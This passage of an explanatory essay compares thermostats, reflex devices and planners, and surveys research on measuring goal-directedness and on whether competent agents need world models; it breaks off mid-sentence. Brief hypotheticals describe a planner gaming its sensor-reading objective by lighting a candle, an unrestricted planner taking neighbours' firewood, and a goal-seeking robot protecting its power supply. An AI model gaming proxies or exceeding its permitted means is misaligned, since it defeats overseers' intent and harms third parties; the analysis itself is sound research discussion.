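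The candle's effect on the planner depends on what the planner's objective refers to. If the planner scores predicted air temperature and its model includes the sensor, it may infer from a second thermometer or from low fuel use that the reading is wrong. If it scores predicted readings, a candle is an easy way to get a high score, and the planner might arrange for one itself.

For the third test, an electrician miswires the unit so that it cools whenever it should heat. G becomes −G, and the room's equation turns into

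τ dT/dt = (Gk − 1) T + T_out − Gk T*

The number multiplying T used to be −(1 + Gk) = −5, so the room returned to its resting temperature. It is now Gk − 1 = +3, so the room moves away from that temperature. The colder the room gets, the harder the unit cools it. At full power, the unit takes the room toward −15, 20 degrees below the air outside.

A planner can make the same mistake. As long as its model represents the unit as a heater, it will choose more power each time it replans. It recovers only if it compares its predictions with what happened and corrects the model. But a controller can also recover without planning. William Powers, a control engineer who developed a theory of behaviour, described an experiment in a 1995 message printed with a later copy of Bourbon and Powers. He and the psychologist Richard Marken secretly reversed the connection between a person's handle and the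 cursor. For about 0.4 seconds, the person and a simple control model both ran away in much the same way. Only the person then regained control. Powers and Marken repaired the model by adding a second level of control, which reversed the first level's action whenever it sensed a runaway.

Finally, suppose the electricity company sends a letter threatening to cut off the power at noon tomorrow. The letter does not change the sensor's reading, so the thermostat carries on as before. The planner might pay the bill, warm the house beforehand or get a backup generator. But a planner that cannot read the letter, or that has a horizon of only six hours, would do no better tonight than the thermostat. A reflex rule such as "when a red letter comes, pay it" would also deal with this threat.

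### Controlled perceptions

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) argues that feedback controllers control their inputs, not their outputs. Engineers can speak of controlling a room's temperature because they shield the sensor from almost everything except the room. Nobody shields an animal's senses in this way, so Powers thought that an animal holds its perceptions steady, just as the thermostat holds its sensor reading steady when someone lights the candle. He called the inner value that the animal compares with its perception a reference signal. This is a set point, but processes inside the organism fix it, whereas a person sets the thermostat's dial.

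This idea, perceptual control theory, reverses the usual way of describing behaviour. In his foreword to Powers (1989), *Living Control Systems*, Marken observes that animals build webs and dams again and again, although the world never disturbs them in the same way twice. To get the same result, they have to vary what they do.

Powers demonstrated the point with people at a screen. A computer added a hidden, slowly changing disturbance to the position of a handle, and the sum fixed the height of a cursor:

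cursor = handle + disturbance

Practised subjects held the cursor level with a row of dots by moving the handle in a mirror image of the disturbance. The correlation between handle and disturbance was normally stronger than 0.99, although subjects could see the disturbance only through its effect on the cursor. The correlation between handle and cursor was normally below 0.1. An experimenter looking for the stimulus behind the movements would therefore have rejected the cursor, even though nothing else could have guided them. Powers estimated a loop gain of at least 30, compared with 4 in the heated room.

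Powers applied the same reasoning to rats that press a lever for food. If a rat keeps its food at 2 pellets a minute, it will press 20 times a minute when each pellet takes 10 presses, and 60 times when each takes 30. If the experimenter also drops in 2 free pellets a minute, the rat will stop pressing. Powers reported that both patterns agreed with earlier observations. The rat's set point stays the same throughout, even though its behaviour changes a great deal.

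Powers proposed a test for the controlled quantity to find out what a system controls. The experimenter guesses a quantity, disturbs it, and works out how much it would vary if the system did not oppose the disturbance. If the quantity varies much less than that, it may be the one the system controls. The experimenter then blocks the system's perception of the quantity, which should make control fail.

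In one trial of this test, four cursors each had a separate disturbance, and a single handle moved two of them one way and two the other. Each subject chose one cursor to hold still. That cursor varied far less than expected, while the other three wandered. Subjects lost control when the chosen cursor was covered with cardboard, but covering any of the others had no effect. Subjects could also hold steady the gap between two cursors or the straightness of a line through three. Powers counted 16 such possibilities on the screen, so neither the equipment nor the handle's movements determined which purpose a person had. By the same test, the thermostat controls its sensor reading rather than the room temperature, since the candle shifts the room by 4 degrees and the reading by only 1.

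It is hard to tell what someone is controlling just by watching them. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed people a video of two pens pulling on a pair of knotted rubber bands. The person on the left had been told to keep the knot over a dot, and moved a pen to cancel the other person's pulls. None of the 102 viewers in the first study worked this out. Many thought the aim was to draw something, such as two kangaroos boxing. In an online study, 13 percent of newcomers answered correctly. Telling viewers to watch the knot barely helped, as 5 of 40 answered correctly, compared with 4 of 39 who were told to watch the pen.

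There is strong evidence that people control their perceptions in tracking tasks, but much less evidence that all behaviour is control of perception. Powers picked his six demonstrations from dozens because they were easy to repeat, and he did not present them as a serious exploration of human nature. People also pursue outcomes they will never perceive, as when they buy life insurance. A defender of the theory could reply that the buyer controls a present belief that the family is safe. But if beliefs count as perceptions, a planner with a detailed world model also controls its perceptions, and the theory no longer distinguishes the planner from a thermostat.

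### Three things "global" can mean

A goal has three kinds of scope that can vary separately, namely which quantity the system steers, over what region and time, and by which means. People sometimes conflate them by describing a thermostat's goal as local and a planner's as global.

| System | Quantity | Region and time | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | One sensor's reading | Beside the sensor, now | One heater |
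| Overnight heating scheduler | Predicted air temperature | One room, until morning | One heater |
| Central bank with an inflation target | A price index | A whole economy, over years | Mainly one interest rate |
| Planner with unrestricted actions | Predicted air temperature | One room, until morning | Anything within its reach |

A goal that covers only one room for one night gives the neighbours little protection unless something also limits how the agent may achieve it. An unrestricted planner with that goal might take their firewood to heat the room. A central bank has a much broader goal but few instruments for pursuing it.

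A controller can affect the wider world without having a goal for it. Exhaust from a furnace spreads through the atmosphere, but it makes no appreciable difference to the thermostat's reading, so the thermostat does nothing to increase or reduce it. Powers would call the exhaust an irrelevant side effect, meaning that it is irrelevant to the controller, though it may matter to others.

### Goals as pictures of the world

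Richard Ngo, who researches theories of agency, means something different when he calls goals local. *On Goal-Models* (Ngo, 2026) compares utility functions, which he calls global but shallow, with goal-models, which he calls local but deep. Both are ways of representing what an agent wants. A utility function gives a number to every possible state of the world. Because it has to apply everywhere, in practice it usually depends on simple features, such as how much people consume. A goal-model is like a world model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be.

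Ngo's example of depth is a cathedral. An architect may have a detailed idea of how every part should fit together, yet be unable to score a half-successful building or choose between lotteries over different cathedrals. The architect can still see what to change next to bring the current building closer to the ideal. Ngo admits that the proposal is not yet fully formed, partly because he has no settled account of what a world model is.

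The set point is about the smallest possible goal-model, a picture of the world with one number in it. But this local picture is hard to contrast with a global utility function, because both can describe the same thermostat. The thermostat's rule, u = k(T* − T), is the negative gradient of ½k(T* − T)² with respect to temperature T, so −½k(T* − T)² can serve as a utility function. It scores every temperature, including ones at which the thermostat would shatter. We can't tell from either description alone whether anything inside the thermostat compares options by that score.

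Ngo gives a more useful account of when agents steer and when they select. Steering works when the goal is close. A chief executive, for example, can keep a company on course by correcting each deviation. A school student who wants to become a chief executive is too far from that goal to steer towards it, and must first choose among plans by how likely they are to succeed. Similarly, a musician chooses a piece before steering through a performance of it. These examples suggest an outer loop that selects and an inner loop that controls, but Ngo puts another controller outside both. He thinks people hold on to identities such as "I'm a good person" and choose goals and plans that preserve them.

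One reader objected that the student is still controlling in Demski's sense, since the student will live through only one career. Selection would be more like learning six dances, performing them all for a coach and keeping the one the coach prefers. The objection seems right about Demski's terms, but it doesn't refute Ngo's observation that small corrections help less when the goal is further away. Another reader asked where identities come from. Ngo replied that new ones win out by fitting earlier ones, and that the series starts with whatever the brain's chemistry once rewarded. An established identity can then withstand a great deal of punishment, as when people hold on to theirs under torture. This explains why identities last, but it also means that reward, not the outermost controller, determined the outermost set point.

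A further comment pointed to a working system that resembles a goal-model, the decision transformer, which learns to predict recorded behaviour, for example in Atari games. The user specifies that the player eventually wins, and the network produces the action that a recorded player who went on to win would probably have taken. It can play decently without a reward function, but it may choose actions that accompanied success without causing it. Suppose its records cover 80 mild nights, when the owner left the heater off and the room stayed warm, and 20 frosty nights, when the owner ran the heater and the room was warm on half of them. If the network has no information about the weather and the user asks for a warm room, it will leave the heater off eight times in nine, even on frosty nights.

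## Telling a goal-directed system from a reflex device by its behaviour

For any device, including a thermostat, there is a utility function that fits its behaviour. This is true even of devices that nobody would say have goals, so a behavioural test of whether a system pursues goals must require more than a utility function that fits.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

Suppose someone will pay a penny to move a room from 18 degrees to 19, a second penny to move it from 19 to 20, and a third to move it from 20 back to 18. A trader can repeat this cycle and collect three pennies each time. Coherence arguments generalise from this example. Roughly, their conclusion is that an agent that never leaves itself open to such losses must act as though it gave every outcome a number and maximised the expected value. A very intelligent AI would presumably have no such vulnerabilities that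 people could spot. Many researchers regard expected-utility maximisers as dangerous, so these arguments may seem to imply that any sufficiently intelligent AI will be dangerous.

Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, rejects this inference because maximising some utility function rules nothing out. Take any policy π, and let h be everything that has happened so far. Define

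U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

Over 100 steps, π collects 100 points, and a policy that departs from it even once collects at most 99, so π maximises U. The same proof works for a planner, a thermostat and a robot that only twitches, because it uses no fact about π.

However, the twitching robot is not trying to twitch, and it stops if its battery runs down. A robot that was trying to twitch as often as possible would have a reason to protect its motors and power supply, and Shah agrees that such a robot could be dangerous.

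The function U succeeds so easily because it rewards actions instead of results. If we allow only functions of the room's temperature, a heater that switches on and off by coin toss fails the test, because such a function makes coin tossing the best policy only if it scores every reachable temperature alike. The thermostat passes with a function that peaks at 20 degrees. The function must also be simple, because a complex enough one could reward exactly the results that some pointless behaviour happens to produce. Shah accepts something like this. A utility function that a program represents explicitly has to be fairly simple, and Shah expects a system that maximises one to be goal-directed most of the time.

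These restrictions come from people's sense of what a goal is, not from the coherence theorems. According to *Literature Review on Goal-Directedness* (Shimi, Campolo and Collman, 2021), Richard Ngo similarly argued that the theorems apply to real agents only once someone limits the preferences to those humans consider relevant, and that it would be more candid to talk about goal-directedness from the start.

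In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defends the weaker claim that coherence pushes agents toward goals even if it does not guarantee them. Training might well provide such a push. If an algorithm scores a network on later results, policies that cycle without making progress will score lower, so the policies that remain should tend to act as though they ranked outcomes. But this is a claim about how people train AI systems, and it needs separate evidence.

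### Predicting by mechanism or by aim

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed judging whether a system has goals by how much attributing goals to it helps us predict it. As Shimi and colleagues explain, Dennett distinguishes three stances toward a system. In the physical stance, we predict its behaviour from the laws of physics, and in the design stance, from the functions of its parts. In the intentional stance, we attribute beliefs and desires to the system and predict that it will act rationally on them. People take this stance when they predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat them. Dennett thinks we should adopt the intentional stance when it lets us predict more accurately or with less effort, and that a system has beliefs and desires exactly when this stance works well on it.

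On this view, Shah's function does not make the robot goal-directed, because nobody can use it to predict the robot without already knowing when the robot twitches. Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, makes this point in terms of program length. A program that models the whole world and then picks whatever maximises the robot's peculiar utility function is much longer than one that prints "twitch" over and over, and it predicts no better. Fernandez therefore calls behaviour goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by modelling a maximiser.

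The length of a program depends on the programming language, but Fernandez points out that changing languages can alter the comparison only by a fixed amount. This amount is much less of a concern for a chess program than for a thermostat, where each description takes about one line and the fixed amount could easily be larger than either.

Fernandez also allows a looser test, in which a system seems goal-directed to someone if treating it as goal-directed is their best way of predicting it. Shah objected that many people without technical training predict their laptops best by treating them as pursuing some goal, but they need not worry that the laptops will take over the world. Another reader raised a practical problem. To find out whether a maximiser is the best model of an AI system, researchers must work out what the system would do and compare it with what various maximisers would do.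 By then they could probably see directly whether the system would deceive them.

### Devices against agents

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's idea into a calculation. They describe a system either as a device, by a rule from inputs to outputs, or as an agent, by a goal that it pursues more or less competently. Let M_d be the probability that a weighted mixture of device descriptions gives to the observed actions, and M_g the probability from a mixture of agent descriptions. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

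P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device chooses its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, so its rule is a table with 24 entries. An agent heads for one of the balloons by a shortest path, with occasional mistakes. The figures below are the negative natural logarithm, in nats, of the probability that each mixture gave to the triangle's moves. A lower figure means better prediction, and each nat of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

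| What the triangle did | Cost as a device | Cost as an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

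Most of these verdicts match intuition. The direct trip to the magenta balloon favours "agent" by odds of more than 900 to 1, and even the clumsy trip to the blue one is strong evidence of goal-seeking, because that balloon is hard to reach by accident. A simple reflex predicts the triangle's path far better than a goal does, although someone watching it turn at walls might say that it wants to avoid them.

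The result of the two-balloon trial depends on which agents the observer allows. The agent mixture has a log loss of 30.3 nats when agents may change goals along the way, but without goal changes the loss rises to 92.1 nats and the device description fits better. On the random walk, both mixtures did worse than guessing blindly among the four moves, which gives a log loss of 100 × ln 4 = 138.6 nats over 100 steps. The formula still gives a 92 percent probability of a device because it considers only agents and devices.

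Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case between a device and an agent. Following Dennett, they compare a device description, "if it is colder than the setting, start heating", with an agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", and find them about equally simple. This is an argument, not an experimental result. Suppose a description that is ℓ bits long gets a prior weight of 2^−ℓ, and both descriptions predict every action correctly. The odds in favour of the agent description then stay at 2^(ℓ_device − ℓ_agent) however long anyone watches, which means even odds if the lengths are equal.

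Orseau and colleagues count some systems as agents even if they don't plan. Their example is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without any search, and they regard it as entirely reactive. But its mechanical description is a huge list of numbers that look arbitrary, while "it wants to win" is very short, so there is a strong reason to take the intentional stance toward it.

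"It wants to win" is a short description partly because of what its measured length leaves out. In the grid, the length of the agent description excludes the map and the computation of shortest paths. Orseau and colleagues note that if long computations count against devices but not against agents, everything may start to look like an agent. They suggest compensating by counting the length of an agent's goal twice.

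### The mouse that usually goes to the cheese

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) score how goal-directed a system is instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. For example, a mouse sees whether a piece of cheese is on its left or right, each equally likely, and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The score measures how much better we can predict these moves by assuming the mouse is trying to reach the cheese than by assuming it picks a side at random.

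The hypothesis has to allow for mice that make mistakes. For each possible success rate, MacDermott and colleagues take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the hypothesis assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. (Randomness in this sense is called entropy, hence the name of the score, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG.) If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese −1, these policies go toward the cheese with probability

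e^β / (e^β + e^−β)

where β measures skill. A β of 0 gives a coin toss, and an infinite β gives a perfect mouse. The 80 percent mouse has β = ln 2, because 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8. The best-fitting policy gives its moves an average log probability of 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, whereas a coin toss gives ln ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's score. A perfect mouse scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69.

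A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since the cheese's position predicts its moves perfectly. A system scores zero for any goal that its actions cannot affect. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a windy grid with a cliff along one edge, the best policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square but only 16.8 when it was three squares long, because more policies do well at an easier task, so success is weaker evidence that the system is aiming for the goal. When the algorithm could choose the utility function, the score stayed between 32 and 36 for every length of goal. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its behaviour better.

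MEG depends only on the policy and the environment, so it cannot distinguish a reflex from a plan when both lead to the same actions. For a decision between two actions, MEG is at most 0 − ln ½ = 0.69 nats, because no log probability exceeds 0. Suppose a thermostat either heats or doesn't at each reading, and heating is the only right choice below 20 degrees and not heating the only right choice above. If the thermostat always chooses correctly, a policy with infinite β predicts every choice with certainty, so the thermostat scores the full 0.69 nats per reading, or 69 over 100 readings. A planner that simulates the whole night before each choice and makes the same choices also scores 69.

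The investigator has to specify which variables the goal may refer to. If these include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the highest possible score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would tell us little, and they would rather measure goals about something further out in the world. If the investigator leaves out the variable that the system actually steers, its score may be misleadingly low.

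They also prove a theorem about distant goals. Suppose tonight's actions can affect next week's temperature only through the state of the house tomorrow morning. Any system's MEG score must then be at least as high for tomorrow's state as for next week's temperature. Investigators can therefore find evidence of a long-range goal without waiting a week. But a high score for tomorrow's state does not show whether the goal ends there, so MEG is a poor guide to how far ahead a system's goals extend.

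### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it is not an agent because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

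In their example, another mouse heads left or right on ice to get cheese. Three times in four it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so heading right gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and heading left with probability 0.3. These probabilities swap if an experimenter puts the cheese on the left 90 percent of the time, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times in four. A mouse that has learned of either change, perhaps over many trials, will start heading left. Kenton and colleagues give algorithms that use such experiments to identify which variables in a causal model are decisions and which are the objectives behind them.

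By this criterion a thermostat is not an agent, because it follows the same rule even when someone replaces the heater with a cooler. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that designed it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that, similarly, a reinforcement learning policy with fixed weights will not, in general, adapt when the effects of its actions change, but training with those changed effects would have produced a different policy. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

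This criterion has two advantages over the comparison of devices and agents. First, it applies even to a single choice between two options, which is too short for a goal to compress but can still change when the circumstances do. Second, someone who saw only a record of the rock's behaviour might conclude that the rock was keeping the water back, but an experiment with a wider pipe would not support that conclusion.

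This test still doesn't separate reflexes from plans. A planner with a fixed model of the unit as a heater fails, while the two-level controller that Powers and Marken built adapts without planning. The result can also depend on when we consider learning to have ended. Suppose someone trains a network in a thousand houses, half with reversed wiring, and it learns the rule "switch the unit on, and if the reading falls, do the opposite from then on". Its weights are then frozen and the rule never changes, but in each house it works out within minutes how to behave. The network adapts if we look at its behaviour in one house, but not if we treat the overall rule as its policy.

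MacDermott and colleagues similarly object that the algorithms in *Discovering Agents* need someone to label certain variables as mechanisms, meaning the settings that fix how other variables behave. The same mouse counts as an agent in a model with these labels but not in an equivalent model without them. They also prefer a score to a yes-or-no answer. They admit that MEG describes a system only in the conditions it has met, and suggest that measuring MEG under interventions might help.

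MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of MEG that becomes negative when a system does worse than chance. In the heated room, the thermostat scores 0.69 per reading with normal wiring. With reversed wiring, it makes the wrong choice every time, so its ordinary score stays at 0.69 but its signed score falls to −0.69. A planner that has corrected its model scores 0.69 with either wiring, as does an adaptive controller once it has recovered.

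### Whether goal-directedness can be measured objectively

In all these methods, an investigator first chooses the variables and the possible goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness therefore cannot be measured objectively, and that a score describes only how well a formal model fits a system.

Some of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples are weak objections to MEG, because every policy has the same utility in them. In one, there is no cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as it would with any other strategy. They infer that every agent counts as goal-directed toward whatever it cannot influence, and they argue similarly about a mouse that a black hole will swallow whichever way it goes. But when every policy has the same utility, the hypothesis that the mouse is pursuing the goal predicts its behaviour no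 better than chance, and MEG is zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, and object that zero is also the highest score available. Even so, zero seems the right score for a goal that the mouse cannot affect.

Rajcic and Søgaard's point about how finely to specify a goal is harder to answer. The mouse might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, cheese to eat now, or an end to its hunger. Experiments can distinguish some of these goals, for example by offering cream cheese, just as holding a candle under a thermostat's sensor can show whether it controls the room's temperature or the thermometer's reading. But we can always describe two more goals that predict the same behaviour in every test so far. Rajcic and Søgaard add that the calculation becomes much harder when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on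 the other's strategy, and the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard are also doubtful about looking for goals inside a system, because different systems can realise the same goal in very different ways. To test this, they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two classification tasks. They then gave the raw weights to another classifier, which did no better than chance at identifying the task each network was trained on. This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because the networks only sorted points into classes. Rajcic and Søgaard also accept that the result may be due to the type of classifier they used on the weights.

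Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, had more success with a different target. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 2 on maths problems, scoring either every token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer or only one or ten random tokens. They reasoned that sparse feedback favours policies that look far ahead, at least in games and similar tasks. A classifier given the models' internal activity could distinguish the two kinds of training, with some noise, even on models trained on another set of problems. However, the classifier learned to recognise a training method, and Xu and Rivera did not separately establish that the sparsely trained models had goals.

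Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion is partly right. A car's speed depends on the frame of reference, but people who agree on the frame can measure the same speed. Similarly, MEG has a definite value once investigators have fixed the environment, the variables and the range of possible goals. Without those choices, the question of whether a thermostat is goal-directed has no definite answer. Rajcic and Søgaard accept the measures as tools, provided researchers state their assumptions. They would prefer to put AI systems in realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without deciding in advance what the goal is.

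### Two beliefs that fit the same record

Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) simplify the observer's task by assuming that the system acts on a world model, always picks the best action according to that model, and correctly predicts the effects of its actions in its familiar environment. They also assume that the observer knows what the system is maximising.

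In Bellot and colleagues' example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the result. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients who take another drug, which holds their blood pressure at the healthy level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that agree exactly on everything seen so far but disagree about these new patients.

| Treatment | Good outcomes seen so far | New patients, by one model | New patients, by the other |
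|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 60% | 80% | 40% |

An AI with one model will choose B for the new patients and an AI with the other will choose A, although nothing in their past behaviour distinguishes them.

Sometimes the record does rule out an action. Bellot and colleagues prove a condition for this, which takes a simple form in the example. The observer can be certain that the AI will not choose A if

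P(healthy pressure and good outcome, with B) > P(healthy pressure and good outcome, with A) + P(unhealthy pressure)

The last term covers patients whose outcomes with healthy blood pressure were never observed. In the worst case, they would all do well on A and badly on B. Here the left side is 0.4 and the right side is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, so the observer cannot exclude A. If instead 90 percent of the original patients had healthy blood pressure, and B worked for 80 percent of them and A for 20 percent, the left side would be 0.72 and the right side 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.28, so the AI would certainly not choose A. Whenever the condition fails for a treatment, two world models fit the record but disagree about whether that treatment is best.

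The more an environment differs from those in which people have watched a system, the less they can predict from a record of its behaviour. They can predict even less if the system might not have a world model, because they must also allow for every reflex that would have produced the same actions.

### New environments and a look inside

The tests differ in what investigators have to be able to do.

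| Question about a heating system | What an investigator needs |
|---|---|
| Does a simple goal predict its actions? | A record of its behaviour and a model of its surroundings |
| Is it steering the air temperature or the reading? | A new environment in which the two come apart |
| Does it adapt when its actions have different effects? | A new environment, with time for it to learn |
| Which of two world models does it act on? | A new environment about which the models disagree |
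| Does it compare options before it acts? | A look inside |

Even the ordinary version of MEG needs more than a record of behaviour, because MacDermott and colleagues must be able to run other policies in the same environment to see what a more or less skilful pursuer of the goal would do there.

Behaviour may not reveal whether a system compares options, because the options that a planner rejects may leave no trace in what it does. New environments still provide indirect evidence. If a system keeps succeeding in situations that neither its designers nor its training prepared it for, a stored list of reflexes becomes a less plausible explanation, though a general learning rule could succeed there too. Psychologists face a similar problem in distinguishing habits from deliberate actions in animals. According to Shimi and colleagues, they characterise habits as automatic and inflexible, and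 goal-directed behaviour as flexible but computationally demanding. Slow responses might therefore be a sign of deliberation in an animal, but not in a network that performs the same number of calculations for every action, whether those calculations amount to a reflex or a short search.

MacDermott and colleagues expect that reading a network's algorithm directly could reveal which variables the network steers, and that this finding might still hold in new environments where a score based on behaviour would not. They also propose using MEG to test whether a network's actions are predictable from a utility function over its own internal states.

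## Whether competence requires a world model and a search

Behaviour alone rarely reveals whether a system compares options. But if only a planner could be competent at a wide enough range of tasks, a good record on such tasks would be evidence of planning, even without a look inside. The argument that capable agents must be planners has five steps:

1. A capable agent meets more situations than it could store responses for.
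2. It therefore has to work out what to do at the time it acts.
3. To work this out, it has to predict the consequences of its actions.
4. Predictions are useful only if the agent compares options by them.
5. Comparing options requires an objective, and the objective has to be about the world.

The number of possible tasks quickly exceeds the number of responses an agent can store. Suppose a heating system has to bring a room to six temperatures in a given order, each chosen from 20 values. That makes 20⁶, or 64 million, possible requests, before counting differences in weather. But the proportional controller's rule, u = k(T* − T), covers all of them if someone moves the set point each time the room gets close. A walker who keeps one hand on the right-hand wall will also get through any maze whose walls are all connected, however large it is, without a map. A simple rule may therefore be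 all an agent needs to choose its actions, so the argument depends on showing that such rules are not enough and that competent agents have to predict.

### What a good regulator has to contain

The best-known result on this point comes from two cyberneticians. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator whose action, together with the state of the system, fixes the outcome. They count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible, which they measure by entropy:

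H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

Suppose half of all days are mild and half are cold. Low heat brings the room to 20 degrees on a mild day and 15 on a cold one, and high heat brings it to 25 and 20 respectively. With low heat every day, the room is at 20 degrees half the time and 15 the other half, so its temperature has an entropy of 1 bit. With low heat on mild days and high heat on cold days, the room is always at 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero.

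Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose a regulator that minimises this entropy sometimes took two different actions in one state. If the actions led to different outcomes, using only the action with the more common outcome would lower the entropy further, which contradicts the assumption. If they led to the same outcome, one of them was superfluous, and Conant and Ashby call a regulator that keeps both "unnecessarily complex".

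The "model" in their title is this rule from states to actions. In the example, the rule is "low heat when mild, high heat when cold", which is a reflex agent's rule and contains no predictions. John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) objects that even a regulator that copies its input to its output would count as a model. The measure of success is also odd, because a room always at 5 degrees has the same zero entropy as one always at 20.

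Conant and Ashby give a reason to want more than a thermostat. A thermostat acts only after an error occurs, while better regulators respond to the error's cause. When cold air blows past a cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body produces heat in advance. Responding early is an advantage, but it requires only a sensor in the right place, and a reflex from skin to muscle could achieve it.

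Wentworth also worked out when a regulator really must store a model. Suppose information arrives in two parts, memory is costly, and the second part determines which of many tasks the regulator faces. Take the earlier choice between starting the heater at four, for 3 units of fuel, and at six, for 1 unit and the risk of a cold room in frost. This time the system reads the forecast in the evening but learns only at four o'clock how much the owner minds a cold room. If p is the chance of frost and c is the loss from a cold room, it should start at four when

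3 < 1 + cp, or p > 2/c

If c is always 10, the regulator needs to remember only whether the chance of frost was above 20 percent. If c could be any number, it has to remember p itself, because chances of 12 and 15 percent call for different starting times when c is 15. Wentworth proves that if the possible tasks are varied enough, a regulator that always decides optimally and remembers as little as possible must store the equivalent of a full probability distribution over the states of the system. This is a model in the ordinary sense, here of the weather, but the regulator can still use a formula to act on it.

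Other versions of the theorem apply more widely but prove less. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can interpret anything that regulates successfully as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them consistently. This includes a doorstop, which has one unchanging "belief", that the door is in a state from which it will stay open. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial, and they stress that the observer chooses the interpretation. Their theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a competent system to make predictions.

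### Generating the disturbance

Control engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in the 1970s. Roughly, as Eduardo Sontag's *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* (2003) summarises it, a system that adapts perfectly to a class of disturbances must contain a part that can generate every disturbance in that class.

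The heated room shows why. When the room is at exactly 20 degrees, the error is zero, so the controller gets no guidance from it. But the heater still has to make up the difference between 20 degrees and the outdoor temperature. If it is always 5 degrees outside, the running total in integral action does this. Now suppose the outdoor temperature rises and falls by 5 degrees over each day. The heater's power has to rise and fall too, with no error to drive it. The controller therefore needs a part that oscillates by itself once a day:

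d²z/dt² = −ω²z + (T* − T)

where ω is 2π divided by 24 hours. Errors adjust the size and timing of the oscillation, which continues when the error is zero. Without this part, the room never quite settles. With Gk = 4, a τ of 10 hours and integral action of moderate strength (G k_i = 1 per hour), it drifts about 1 degree above and below the set point each day.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) applies the principle to household thermostats and notes that a simple on-off thermostat lacks even the integrator it would need to handle constant disturbances, so the temperature keeps cycling.

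The internal model principle applies only to perfect regulation, but for most people it is enough to keep a room within a degree of the set point. The principle also needs a further condition, such as robustness, meaning that the controller still works if the room differs slightly from what its designer expected. Without such a condition, a perfectly insulated room would be a counterexample, because it holds its temperature without containing anything that resembles the weather. Extending the principle beyond linear systems takes more assumptions, and *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them as "rather difficult to motivate".

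A controller that meets these conditions has a model of its disturbances, but not necessarily of the effects of its own actions. The daily oscillator reproduces the rhythm of the weather. It can't predict how cold the room would get if the heater stayed off, so it wouldn't help to compare plans.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an intelligent agent can keep observing the world instead of representing it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent that is good at many multi-step tasks must also contain a model of the world.

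Their theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, in which any state is reachable from any other and the effects of actions never change. The agent sees the full state, receives a goal and follows a fixed policy. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Let P be the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to a particular next state. Richens and colleagues show how to calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's policy alone, with an error of at most

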